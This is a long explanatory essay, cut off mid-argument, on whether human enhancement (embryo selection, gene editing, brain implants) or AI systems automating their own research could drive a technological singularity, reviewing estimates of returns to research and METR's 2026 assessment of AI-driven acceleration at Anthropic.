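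The copies matter only if they are cheap. If a copy costs 200 times as much as a professional, a laboratory should hire people as long as it can find them. Once a copy costs less than a professional, the supply of minds depends on output again, as it did when farmers used extra grain to raise more children. The speed of the loop then depends on how well the copies can divide the work, and the loop could still stall at a problem that no ordinary mind can solve. Until the last few years, though, ordinary human minds had solved every problem on the way to modern technology.

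## Improving human intelligence

According to step 4 of the argument, either improved humans or new intelligences could take research past the limit set by human minds. Improving humans doesn't require working out how to build a mind from nothing. Vinge thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI, because the hardest design problems are already solved in humans.

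### Amplifying people without changing them

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart used the term "intelligence amplification" for improving the whole system of a person and the tools, language and methods that the person has learned to use. Such a system can behave more intelligently than an unaided person, even though the person is no more intelligent than before.

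Engelbart's example was an imaginary writing machine, much like an electric typewriter with a pen-like sensor. A writer could sweep the sensor over lines of an old draft, and the machine would type them again in a new order. This would save typing, but Engelbart expected wider effects. Someone who can easily rearrange a draft can write down thoughts in any order, keep track of more complicated arguments and adopt working methods that used to be too laborious. He also tried the reverse by fastening a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower and less precise. He asked how civilisation would have developed if people had never had an easier tool to write with.

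An intelligence amplifier differs from an ordinary tool only in degree, by how much it changes the way a person works. Engelbart's machine now exists as the word processor, which hardly anyone considers an intelligence amplifier. Research productivity fell even as such tools spread, so amplifiers of this kind belong with the tools in step 3. Improving humans is a separate way out only if the improvement changes the brain itself or connects to it far more closely than a keyboard does.

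Vinge wanted more research on partnerships between people and programs, and suggested letting such teams into chess tournaments. The teams did well for some years, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their play. Amplifying human intelligence this way may therefore work only while the person can do something the program can't.

### Choosing among embryos

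Psychologists scale IQ tests so that the average score is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, which puts about two thirds of people between 85 and 115. Genes account for a good part of the differences in scores, through thousands of variants that each have a very small effect.

Embryo selection uses these variants during in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which typically gives a couple about five usable embryos. A laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo, and a program adds up the estimated effects of the embryo's variants to get a polygenic score. The estimates come from studies that compare the genomes and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. The clinic then implants the embryo with the highest score.

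The expected gain depends on how far apart the embryos' predicted IQs lie. On a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above it. So

average gain = standard deviation of the embryos' predicted IQs × 1.54 (for ten embryos) or 1.16 (for five)

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in a 2014 paper that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they took the standard deviation among a couple's embryos to be 7.5 points. The best of ten would be expected to score 1.54 standard deviations above the average, or about 11.5 points. Achieving this gain would require a test that could detect all of the differences among the embryos, and no such test existed.

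In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a real polygenic score with the genomes and cognitive test results of 919 young men from the Greek air force. They paired the men at random and simulated ten offspring for each pair. Choosing the offspring with the highest score out of ten added about 3 IQ points, and choosing from five added about 2.5.

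Their score explained only 4.3 percent of the variation in IQ, so its correlation with IQ was √0.043, or about 0.21. Siblings have half the genetic variance of the population, which further divides the standard deviation by √2. The embryos' predicted IQs therefore had a standard deviation of 15 × 0.21 / √2, or about 2.2 points, compared with Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5. Multiplying 2.2 by 1.16 gives an expected gain of roughly 2.5 points. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the weak score, since having five embryos instead of ten would have lowered the 2014 estimate only to 8.7.

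A better score also helps much more than extra embryos. Karavani and colleagues calculated that a score explaining four times as much of the variation would double the gain, while choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten would multiply it by only 1.7.

Researchers disagree about how well polygenic scores can predict intelligence. The sceptical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses data on siblings to estimate that the scores can explain at most 14 percent of the variation, which would mean a gain of 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. It adds that when a person takes an IQ test twice, a month apart, the results differ by 8 points on average. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, puts the limit at 33 percent or more, which would mean a gain of about 9 points.

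Companies now report gains of a similar size. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 essay whose author discloses a conflict of interest, cites the company Herasight's estimate of a 6-point gain from only five embryos. By the calculation above, a gain that large would require a score that explains about 24 percent of the variation, well over the sceptic's ceiling. Poor tests may account for part of the disagreement, because random errors in a short test hide some of the effect of genes. Gwern's own ceiling rises to 44 percent with better testing.

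| Estimate | Embryos | Variation in IQ explained by the score | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 10 | 50 percent (implied) | 11.5 |
| Gwern, ceiling | 10 | 33 percent | 9 |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, ceiling | 10 | 14 percent | 6 |
| Herasight | 5 | 24 percent (implied) | 6 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 10 | 4.3 percent | 3 |
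| Karavani and colleagues | 5 | 4.3 percent | 2.5 |

The result for any one child is much less certain than the average result. Karavani and colleagues calculated that if a score explained 30 percent of the variation in IQ and a couple chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos, the child's expected IQ would be 109. The 95 percent range, however, was 84 to 134, with about a one in four chance of being below average. They also looked at height in 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the siblings' average in five.

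The gain also shrinks because the best embryo may fail to implant or the pregnancy may miscarry. Gwern estimated from data on two groups of IVF patients that such losses would have cut a theoretical gain of 3 points to less than 0.7.

Parents can already pay companies to score their IVF embryos for traits such as intelligence. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports prices of up to $50,000 on top of the cost of IVF. The companies say they have scored thousands of embryos and helped create dozens of babies, possibly hundreds. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics says the science cannot yet produce reliable estimates. *Want a tall, smart child?*, by researchers at the University of Melbourne, puts the expected gain at perhaps a few IQ points. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, from September 2026, advises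 against routinely choosing embryos by these scores alone. The first child selected with a polygenic score was born in 2020, so it will be years before anyone can compare the predictions with how these children turn out as adults.

### Many rounds of selection before birth

Shulman and Bostrom thought a second technology could make embryo selection far more powerful. Iterated embryo selection would breed several generations in the laboratory before any child was born:

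1. Read the DNA of a group of embryos and keep those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes add up to something large.

If making the eggs and sperm for each round of iterated embryo selection takes six months or less, ten rounds would take about five years at most, compared with about 250 years for ten ordinary generations. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* puts the theoretical gain at several standard deviations, which for IQ would mean 45 points or more. According to *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

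The main technical obstacle to iterated selection is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Gwern guessed that iterated selection was more than ten years away and that the first embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million. In May 2026, NPR still listed lab-grown eggs and sperm as part of a futurist vision, alongside artificial wombs and embryo editing.

Even if the cells were available, the size of the gain would be uncertain. Polygenic scores describe differences among existing people, and nobody knows whether the small effects would keep adding up in someone with far more favourable variants than any living person has. Choosing the number of donors is also difficult, because a small group leads to inbreeding, which brings harmful recessive genes together, while a large group makes the children less closely related to the parents who raise them.

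Gene editing would use a tool such as CRISPR to change an embryo's DNA directly, instead of selecting among embryos whose genes were combined by chance. *How to Make Superbabies*, an enthusiastic forum post, predicts that 300 edits could give someone a stronger predisposition to genius than anyone has ever had, if researchers could first study the genomes and IQ scores of a million people.

Editing requires more knowledge than selection does. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a genetic score can use a variant that is only near the one affecting the trait. An edit has to change the variant that has the effect, and scientists mostly don't know which variants affect IQ. According to Gwern, each edit also risks damaging the cell, and current methods can make only a few different edits at once. The children born in China in 2018 from edited embryos had changes to a single gene.

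Cloning avoids the need to know which genetic variants affect intelligence. Gwern estimates that clones of exceptional people could score three or four standard deviations above average. A clone's genome would be known in advance, but the clone would start life as a baby, like any other child. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human.

### Interfaces, schooling and drugs

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons, usually through electrodes, and software learns which patterns go with which intended movements or words. Some interfaces also send signals into the brain.

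Brain implants can turn attempted speech into text faster than ordinary typing, but at only about half the speed of speech. In 2023, two teams in California reported implants that did this for paralysed people at 62 and 78 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character because so much of it is predictable, so a typical word and the space after it carry about six bits. The implants therefore produced 6 to 8 bits a second, compared with about 5 for someone typing 50 words a minute and about 15 for someone speaking 150 words a minute.

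In 1993 Vinge thought that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims. That is about 1,000 words a minute on the same scale. He thought a connection to the optic nerve could carry around a million bits a second.

A brain-computer interface that speeds up output would greatly help someone who can't speak, but it would do little for research. Typing an 8,000-word paper at 50 words a minute takes less than three hours, while the work behind it can take a year. The implants of 2023 also required people to form the words in their heads first. Faster input is no more promising, because the eyes already take in far more than a reader can think about. To make a healthy person more intelligent, an interface would have to do part of the thinking, perhaps by exchanging half-formed ideas with a computer, and no trial has shown anything like this.

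Vinge thought that adding a new high-speed path to the brain would be vastly harder than using an existing one. He suggested having the connection in place while the brain was still forming, starting with animal embryos. If that is necessary, an interface loses its main advantage over genetic methods, which is that adults could use it.

*SRG 4* describes the gains available from measures such as better nutrition as modest. Studies suggest that an extra year of schooling adds one to five IQ points. But most researchers in rich countries ate well as children and spent about twenty years in education, so they have little left to gain. Better nutrition and schooling matter more where many children are malnourished or leave school early, because they increase the number of people who could become researchers. Stimulant drugs can help tired people keep working, but there is little evidence that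 they help healthy people solve harder problems.

### A generation every 25 years

Human enhancement could drive a singularity only if its feedback loop were both strong and fast. If genetic enhancement raised research output by 30 percent per generation, and a generation took 25 years, output would grow by just over 1 percent a year. The 30 percent is an assumption, because nobody has a reliable way to convert IQ points into discoveries.

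Over a century, this would nearly triple what a given number of researchers could do. But if the number of researchers stayed the same, each generation would have to achieve about three and a half times as much as the one before to offset the 5 percent yearly fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. Ordinary embryo selection is very unlikely to come close to that, but iterated selection might if its advocates are right about the size of the gain.

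Speed is a harder problem, because iterated selection shortens the breeding but not the childhood. Each cycle takes 30 years: five in the laboratory and 25 for growing up and training. To sustain growth of even 10 percent a year, each cycle would have to multiply research output about 17-fold. Noema's *Optimized Offspring* contrasts genes, which people inherit slowly over generations, with culture, which lets them pass on information quickly. Parents can teach their children something they learned last week, but they can pass on a better genome only to children not yet born. As long as cycles have a minimum length, Ord's theorem rules out singular growth, however large the improvements are.

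A brain-computer interface that adults could upgrade could create a feedback loop many times faster than one that depends on children growing up, even with delays for surgery, safety trials and learning to use each new device. If a new version came out every two years, each would need to raise research output by only about 2 percent to match the genetic example. With a 30 percent gain every two years, output would grow by 14 percent a year and increase 27-fold in the time it takes one generation to grow up. Users could also start designing the next version immediately. However, there is no evidence yet that the loop would be strong, because no interface has made a healthy researcher more productive.

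### Safety, fairness and consent

Selecting for one trait can change others. Karavani and colleagues note that higher IQ is associated with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders but a higher risk of autism and anorexia. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* replies that parents whose daughter came top of her class would not be dismayed by her slightly higher risk of anorexia, and that selection only picks from natural variation. This is a good answer for a couple choosing among five embryos, but a poor one for iterated selection or hundreds of edits, which might produce people unlike anyone doctors have ever seen.

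Enhancement could also widen inequality. Vinge feared that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". The price of reading a genome has fallen from about $100 million in 2000 to around $100, so the testing may become cheap, but IVF still costs about $15,000 in the United States and puts women through weeks of hormones and minor surgery. The scores also work best for people of European descent, who supplied most of the genetic data. According to Herasight, a European family with five embryos can cut a child's risk of diabetes by 47 percent, compared with 29 percent for an African family.

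Unlike an adult considering an implant, an embryo can't consent to being selected. Nobody chooses their own genes, but a selected child may have to live with expectations that other children don't face. The bioethicist James Tabery told NPR that parents might ask why a child they had paid to make smart was doing badly at school. The objection is stronger for iterated selection, because the first children would be subjects of an experiment they couldn't refuse. The philosopher Robert Sparrow calls iterated selection "in vitro eugenics" in an abstract quoted by *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*.

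These concerns could also slow the loop. A cautious regulator might want to see the first enhanced children reach adulthood in good health before allowing the next step. If that added 20 years to each generation, the growth of 30 percent per generation in the earlier example would average about 0.6 percent a year instead of 1 percent.

### What one enhanced generation could start

Enhanced people might make a breakthrough that sets off a faster feedback loop, such as working out how to emulate a brain or how to build machines that do research. They would then not have to keep their own loop going, so a slow method of enhancement would need to succeed only once.

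In *New Paper* (2013), MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, suggested that apart from brain emulation, iterated selection might be the only way of raising human intelligence that could substantially change the odds of developing AI safely. MIRI could not tell whether the odds would improve. Smarter people might be wiser about AI, but they might also speed up work on its abilities more than work on its safety, because work on abilities is easier to divide among many researchers.

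Breakthroughs may depend more on a few exceptional people than on average intelligence, but a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of exceptional people. If everyone's IQ rose by 6 points, about three and a half times as many people would score above 145. Embryo selection requires IVF, however, and only 2 to 3 percent of American babies are conceived that way. If all of them gained 6 points and were otherwise typical, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 6 percent. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

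The larger gains would also take decades to affect research. A child born from a selected embryo in 2026 would start a research career around 2050, and a child born through iterated selection would start later. By then, people without enhancement may already have built machines that do research.

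## Machines that do research on machines

Training one of the largest AI models takes a few months, much less time than a person takes to grow up, and every copy can start work on the day training ends. The copies can also work on their own successors. Ord's early examples of AI helping to improve AI include its use in 2016 to find better ways of training neural networks and in 2022 to speed up matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Ord counts all such work as recursive self-improvement, whether machines do nearly all of it or very little, and whether progress becomes explosive or soon fizzles out.

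### The gap in Good's argument

Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. His reasoning has five steps:

1. People build a machine that surpasses them at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is a better designer than they are.
3. People managed to design this machine, so the machine can design a better one.
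4. The better machine is also a better designer, so it can design one that is better still.
5. This continues until machines have left human intelligence far behind.

The first four steps don't specify the size of the improvements. Suppose intelligence has a numerical scale and each machine is 10 percent better than its designer. After 25 generations, the latest machine is almost eleven times as intelligent as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, to 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, every machine is still better than the one before, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. The word "unquestionably" is therefore unjustified at step 5, because a better designer won't necessarily find a proportionally better design.

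Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used AI for a machine of human-level intelligence, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises were that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allowed that "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines, could prevent this.

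Chalmers supported the step from AI to AI+ by arguing that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can keep improving. Programming is extendible. Human reproduction also creates human-level minds, but it is not extendible, because parents cannot refine it to produce a superhuman mind. For the step to AI++, he relied on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportional increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The thesis is true in the example with steady 10 percent gains and false in the one where the gains halve.

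He thought gains might even grow. He argued that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small in the scheme of things, but it enabled Turing to design a computer when an average person could design nothing of importance. That is some evidence for high returns to intelligence, though Turing worked before anyone had found the easy ideas about computers. An equally talented designer would find it much harder to make as large a difference to computing now.

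Yudkowsky framed the size of the gains as a question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking power results from using thinking power to improve minds. He argued from human evolution that returns do not fall off sharply, since natural selection went on favouring larger brains for millions of years. But natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, not the ability to design brains. The history of computer chess seems to be evidence against his conclusion, at least when progress is measured on the Elo scale. Yudkowsky proposed that each side should write down its return-on-investment curve and say which curves were already inconsistent with history. The economic models of 2025 and 2026 are largely an attempt to do this.

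### How machines close the loop

Machines could restore the old loop between output and researchers in two ways. Higher output pays for more machines, much as better harvests once fed more people. Better software also lets each machine do more research. This second effect has no real counterpart in farming, because a better plough did not improve the brains of people already alive.

The starting number of AI researchers could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs lasting up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues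 allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, but even 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ. By contrast, all the world's AI chips could run only about 2,000 emulated human brains.

The estimate assumes that an AI system with the skill of an expert researcher would cost no more to run than present models. It also leaves open how many of the 20 million would have anything useful to do. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining a company with only a tenth of its researchers, whose progress would probably slow dramatically. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that ten times as many researchers would speed progress up to the same degree, because a company could be badly hurt by losing most of its researchers and still have little use for millions more.

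The workforce would also keep growing. According to Chan and colleagues, the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and much of the fall comes from software. They expect the current pace of improvement to multiply an automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. By comparison, research effort in the United States took about eighty years to grow 23-fold.

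Machines that build other machines may matter more to the wider economy than machines that do research. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2025), Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic models and found that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone.

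### Software, chip designs and factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops through which AI can improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better ways to build, train and run AI. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and finds better ways to manufacture them. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build the factories and make more chips. The table gives Forethought's rough estimates of the chance that each loop could keep AI progress accelerating without the other two.

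| Loop | Work that machines must take over | Main delay | Chance that it is strong enough alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | months, to train a new model | about 50 percent | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | research at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC | many months, to refit factories and print chips | about 65 percent | a millionfold |
| Chip production | all the labour of making chips | years, to build factories | about 80 percent | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

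The feedback loops most likely to be strong are also the slowest. Chip production is the most likely because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so doubling the inputs already doubles the output. Any improvement in the robots' design would then make growth accelerate. Scarce materials could prevent this, but in the past, innovation has more than made up for shortages. In software research, doubling the inputs may not double the output, because teams can duplicate each other's work.

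Forethought expects machines to take over software research first because the work is entirely digital, AI companies can study their own employees doing it, and results come back quickly. In chip research, by contrast, much of the knowledge passes between specialists and never appears in data that a model could learn from. Making chips also requires robots, which have improved more slowly than software.

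The loops can work together. Forethought estimates a chance of about 75 percent that software and chip technology together could sustain acceleration, rising to 90 percent when chip production is included. If the estimates for the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be 82.5 percent for the first two loops and 96.5 percent for all three. Forethought's lower figures imply that it thinks the loops could fail for shared reasons. These figures also exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the real chances are lower.

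To estimate how much software could improve, Forethought compares AI training with human learning. It supposes that training the first AI as capable as a top human expert will take 10^29 arithmetic operations, compared with about 10^24 for everything a human brain does while learning. Matching the brain would therefore be a 100,000-fold improvement. The remaining ten-millionfold is a guess about how much more efficient than the brain software could become.

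Forethought finds several sequences of events plausible. In one, software and chip research are too weak to start the acceleration, which begins slowly once robots are making chips. In another, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and slower growth through chips and factories follows later.

### Measuring the returns to software research

Forethought's 50 percent figure for software depends on r, the returns to research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson showed how to estimate r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of the number of researchers. If efficiency doubles every six months and the number of researchers doubles every nine, r is 1.5, and progress in a fully automated loop would keep accelerating.

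Eth and Davidson measured efficiency by how much computing a fixed level of performance requires. Training an image-recognition system to a given standard took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. The doubling time was four to six months for translation and 25 days for the video game Dota. The training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running them halved every 3.6 months, partly because chips became cheaper and profit margins shrank. Eth and Davidson settled on an efficiency doubling time of six months for both training and running language models.

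Small changes in such figures change the answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts staff growth at leading laboratories at 2.4-fold a year, or a doubling every 9.5 months. At that rate, r is about 1.6 if efficiency doubles every six months and about 1.2 if it doubles every eight. If doubling takes 14 months, the slow end of the range, r is about 0.7 and the loop dies out. In computing as a whole, nearly half of all classes of algorithms have seen almost no gain in efficiency over several decades, so a future kind of AI might not improve as quickly as language models have.

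Other estimates of r are also mostly above 1, but not by much. In 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated it at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three branches of AI research and got central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Only one of the three had a 90 percent interval entirely above 1.

Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Using these values, Chan and colleagues calculate that if research were fully automated, each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times its present pace after about 17 months.

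That λ is suspicious, because a value above 1 means each researcher achieves more as the field gets more crowded, the opposite of a parallelisation penalty. The choice of λ matters even if r is right, because the loop's acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, while their ratio determines whether it runs away. With the same ratio, the 17 months would become 23 if λ were 1 and 44 if it were 0.5.

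Chan and colleagues list several further weaknesses:

- The estimates measure the efficiency of training a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the efficiency of running one. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar.
- Computing power grew quickly over the same period, and some improvements work well only on very large computers. The estimates may credit software with gains that would not have happened without more chips, which would make r too high.
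- Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. This would make r too low.
- Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by counting the authors of papers. Ideas from people outside the chosen field don't appear in the count, and authors who contributed little do.

A more basic problem is that all the data come from a period when people did the research. Economists have mostly tested Jones's equation on technologies that improve by a few percent a year. Applying it to millions of machine researchers extends it far beyond that evidence. Trammell still thinks automated research would probably produce a technological explosion, but he thinks the usual statistical case for this is weaker than it looks.

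### The explosion condition

Software research does not have to sustain the explosion alone. The model by Davidson and colleagues combines research on software, chips and technology in general with the economy that pays for it. The condition for explosive growth is a sum of four terms:

a(software)/β(software) + a(chips)/β(chips) + a(general)/(0.6 × β(general)) + a(production) > 1

Each a is the share of people's tasks in that sector that machines have taken over, and β is the strength of diminishing returns. The 0.6 is labour's share of national income.

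To see where the terms come from, suppose total machine labour rises by 1 percent. If machines do 5 percent of chip research, the effective input to that research rises by 0.05 percent. With a β of 0.2, chips eventually become 0.05/0.2, or 0.25 percent, better, and better chips supply more machine labour. Software works the same way. General research raises productivity across the economy. Output rises further because some of it becomes new equipment, and dividing by 0.6 accounts for this. Machines also produce goods directly, and the extra income buys more machines. If the four effects add up to more than the original 1 percent, each round is bigger than the last.

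In the main example, machines do all software research and 5 percent of everything else.

| Sector | Share automated | β | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 100 percent | 1 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 5 percent | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| General research | 5 percent | 3.1 | 0.03 |
| Production of goods and services | 5 percent | none | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 1.33 |

The total is comfortably above 1, but software alone would be exactly at the threshold. If β for software were 1.5 instead of 1, its contribution would fall to 0.67 and the total to just under 1. Automating only a fifth of chip research would contribute 1.00, as much as automating all software research. However, the historical β of 0.2 probably overstates chips' contribution, because it reflects growth in all research spending, including equipment, and Forethought expects lower returns from extra thinking alone.

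If machines took over the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 percent would be enough for explosive growth, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the model in World Commerce Review. The 13 percent counts only tasks that people still do, so it excludes the 81 percent of all tasks that Jones and Tonetti estimated machines already did in 2023. AI also has to take over the tasks in such a way that better chips and software keep increasing the amount of work done, unlike a loom, which does not become faster when someone improves a program.

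The condition gives the direction of growth but not its speed. To estimate the speed, Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent automation elsewhere, the simulation reached a singularity within six years.

The six years begin only once machines can do every part of software research. The model also assumes there are no physical limits, which would stop technology from becoming infinite, and that any number of researchers can work in parallel. The simple calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between tasks. If tasks are weak links instead, automating a fixed 5 percent of them contributes less and less over time, so machines have to keep taking over new tasks.

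### Whether partial automation is enough

The loop could start to accelerate before machines do all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether it already had. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI systems could drive without any growth in human labour or computing power. Its strength is the product of three numbers, which must exceed 1:

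- the returns to research, r
- the effect of AI capability on research effort
- the effect of software efficiency on AI capability

They set the first number at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must roughly triple research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

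The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported being four times as productive. That is very likely an overestimate, but even so it comes to only 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, they would have become about nine times as productive. On these figures the strength of the loop is about 0.6, so each improvement leads to a smaller further improvement.

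This result is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7 percent a point, below the reported gain of 9 percent. That gain is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

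These findings don't contradict the six-year simulation, because Davidson and colleagues describe what would follow once machines do all software research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop in which people still do much of it. Both assume returns of about 1 for software, which would leave even full automation at the threshold unless chips or the wider economy added to the feedback.

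An acceleration could also be real but limited to a narrow set of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve AI software from the broader ones that the economy needs. Machines learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, so they might become extremely good at making software efficient while remaining mediocre at running a hospital.

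Even within software, progress might come in spurts. If AI improves only some of the processes that a model needs, the others soon become the bottleneck. Some processes are also close to their limit. For example, a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Feedback in AI research may be strong enough to cause runaway growth across the industry even if it is too weak to do so within any one company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research becomes harder, and extends the comparison to several developers that learn from one another. Suppose each improvement leads to 0.6 further improvements at the company that made it and 0.5 at rivals that copy it. The total is 1.1, so improvements multiply across the industry, although 0.6 is too low to sustain growth within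 one company. A regulator who measured each company's internal loop separately would miss this growth.

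## What the evidence from AI laboratories shows

In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for this kind of feedback. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is probably the best outside evidence on whether the research loop is already speeding up at a leading laboratory.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work on the estimate took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

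### How much faster Anthropic is improving

METR's main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how difficulty varies between benchmark tasks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

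When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, and then including other developers' models could distort the comparison.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They said that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. That range is a judgement based partly on non-public evidence.

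*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the staff had no consensus.

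The 80 percent applies only to the increase in pace. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would still be improving its models at 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, AI has added about a third of the old pace, a useful but not dramatic gain.

AI at the laboratories mostly helps people do research. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try many more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" of this.

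### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's reason, that the details could speed up other developers, is plausible, but outsiders cannot check the main conclusion without that evidence. The public benchmark analysis alone is consistent with a speed-up as small as 1.1, and METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure are almost entirely missing.

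Anthropic's own estimates are at least close to METR's. In the public version of an August report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

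### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, because their labour is only one of the things that progress depends on. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates an uplift of about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The inference has four steps:

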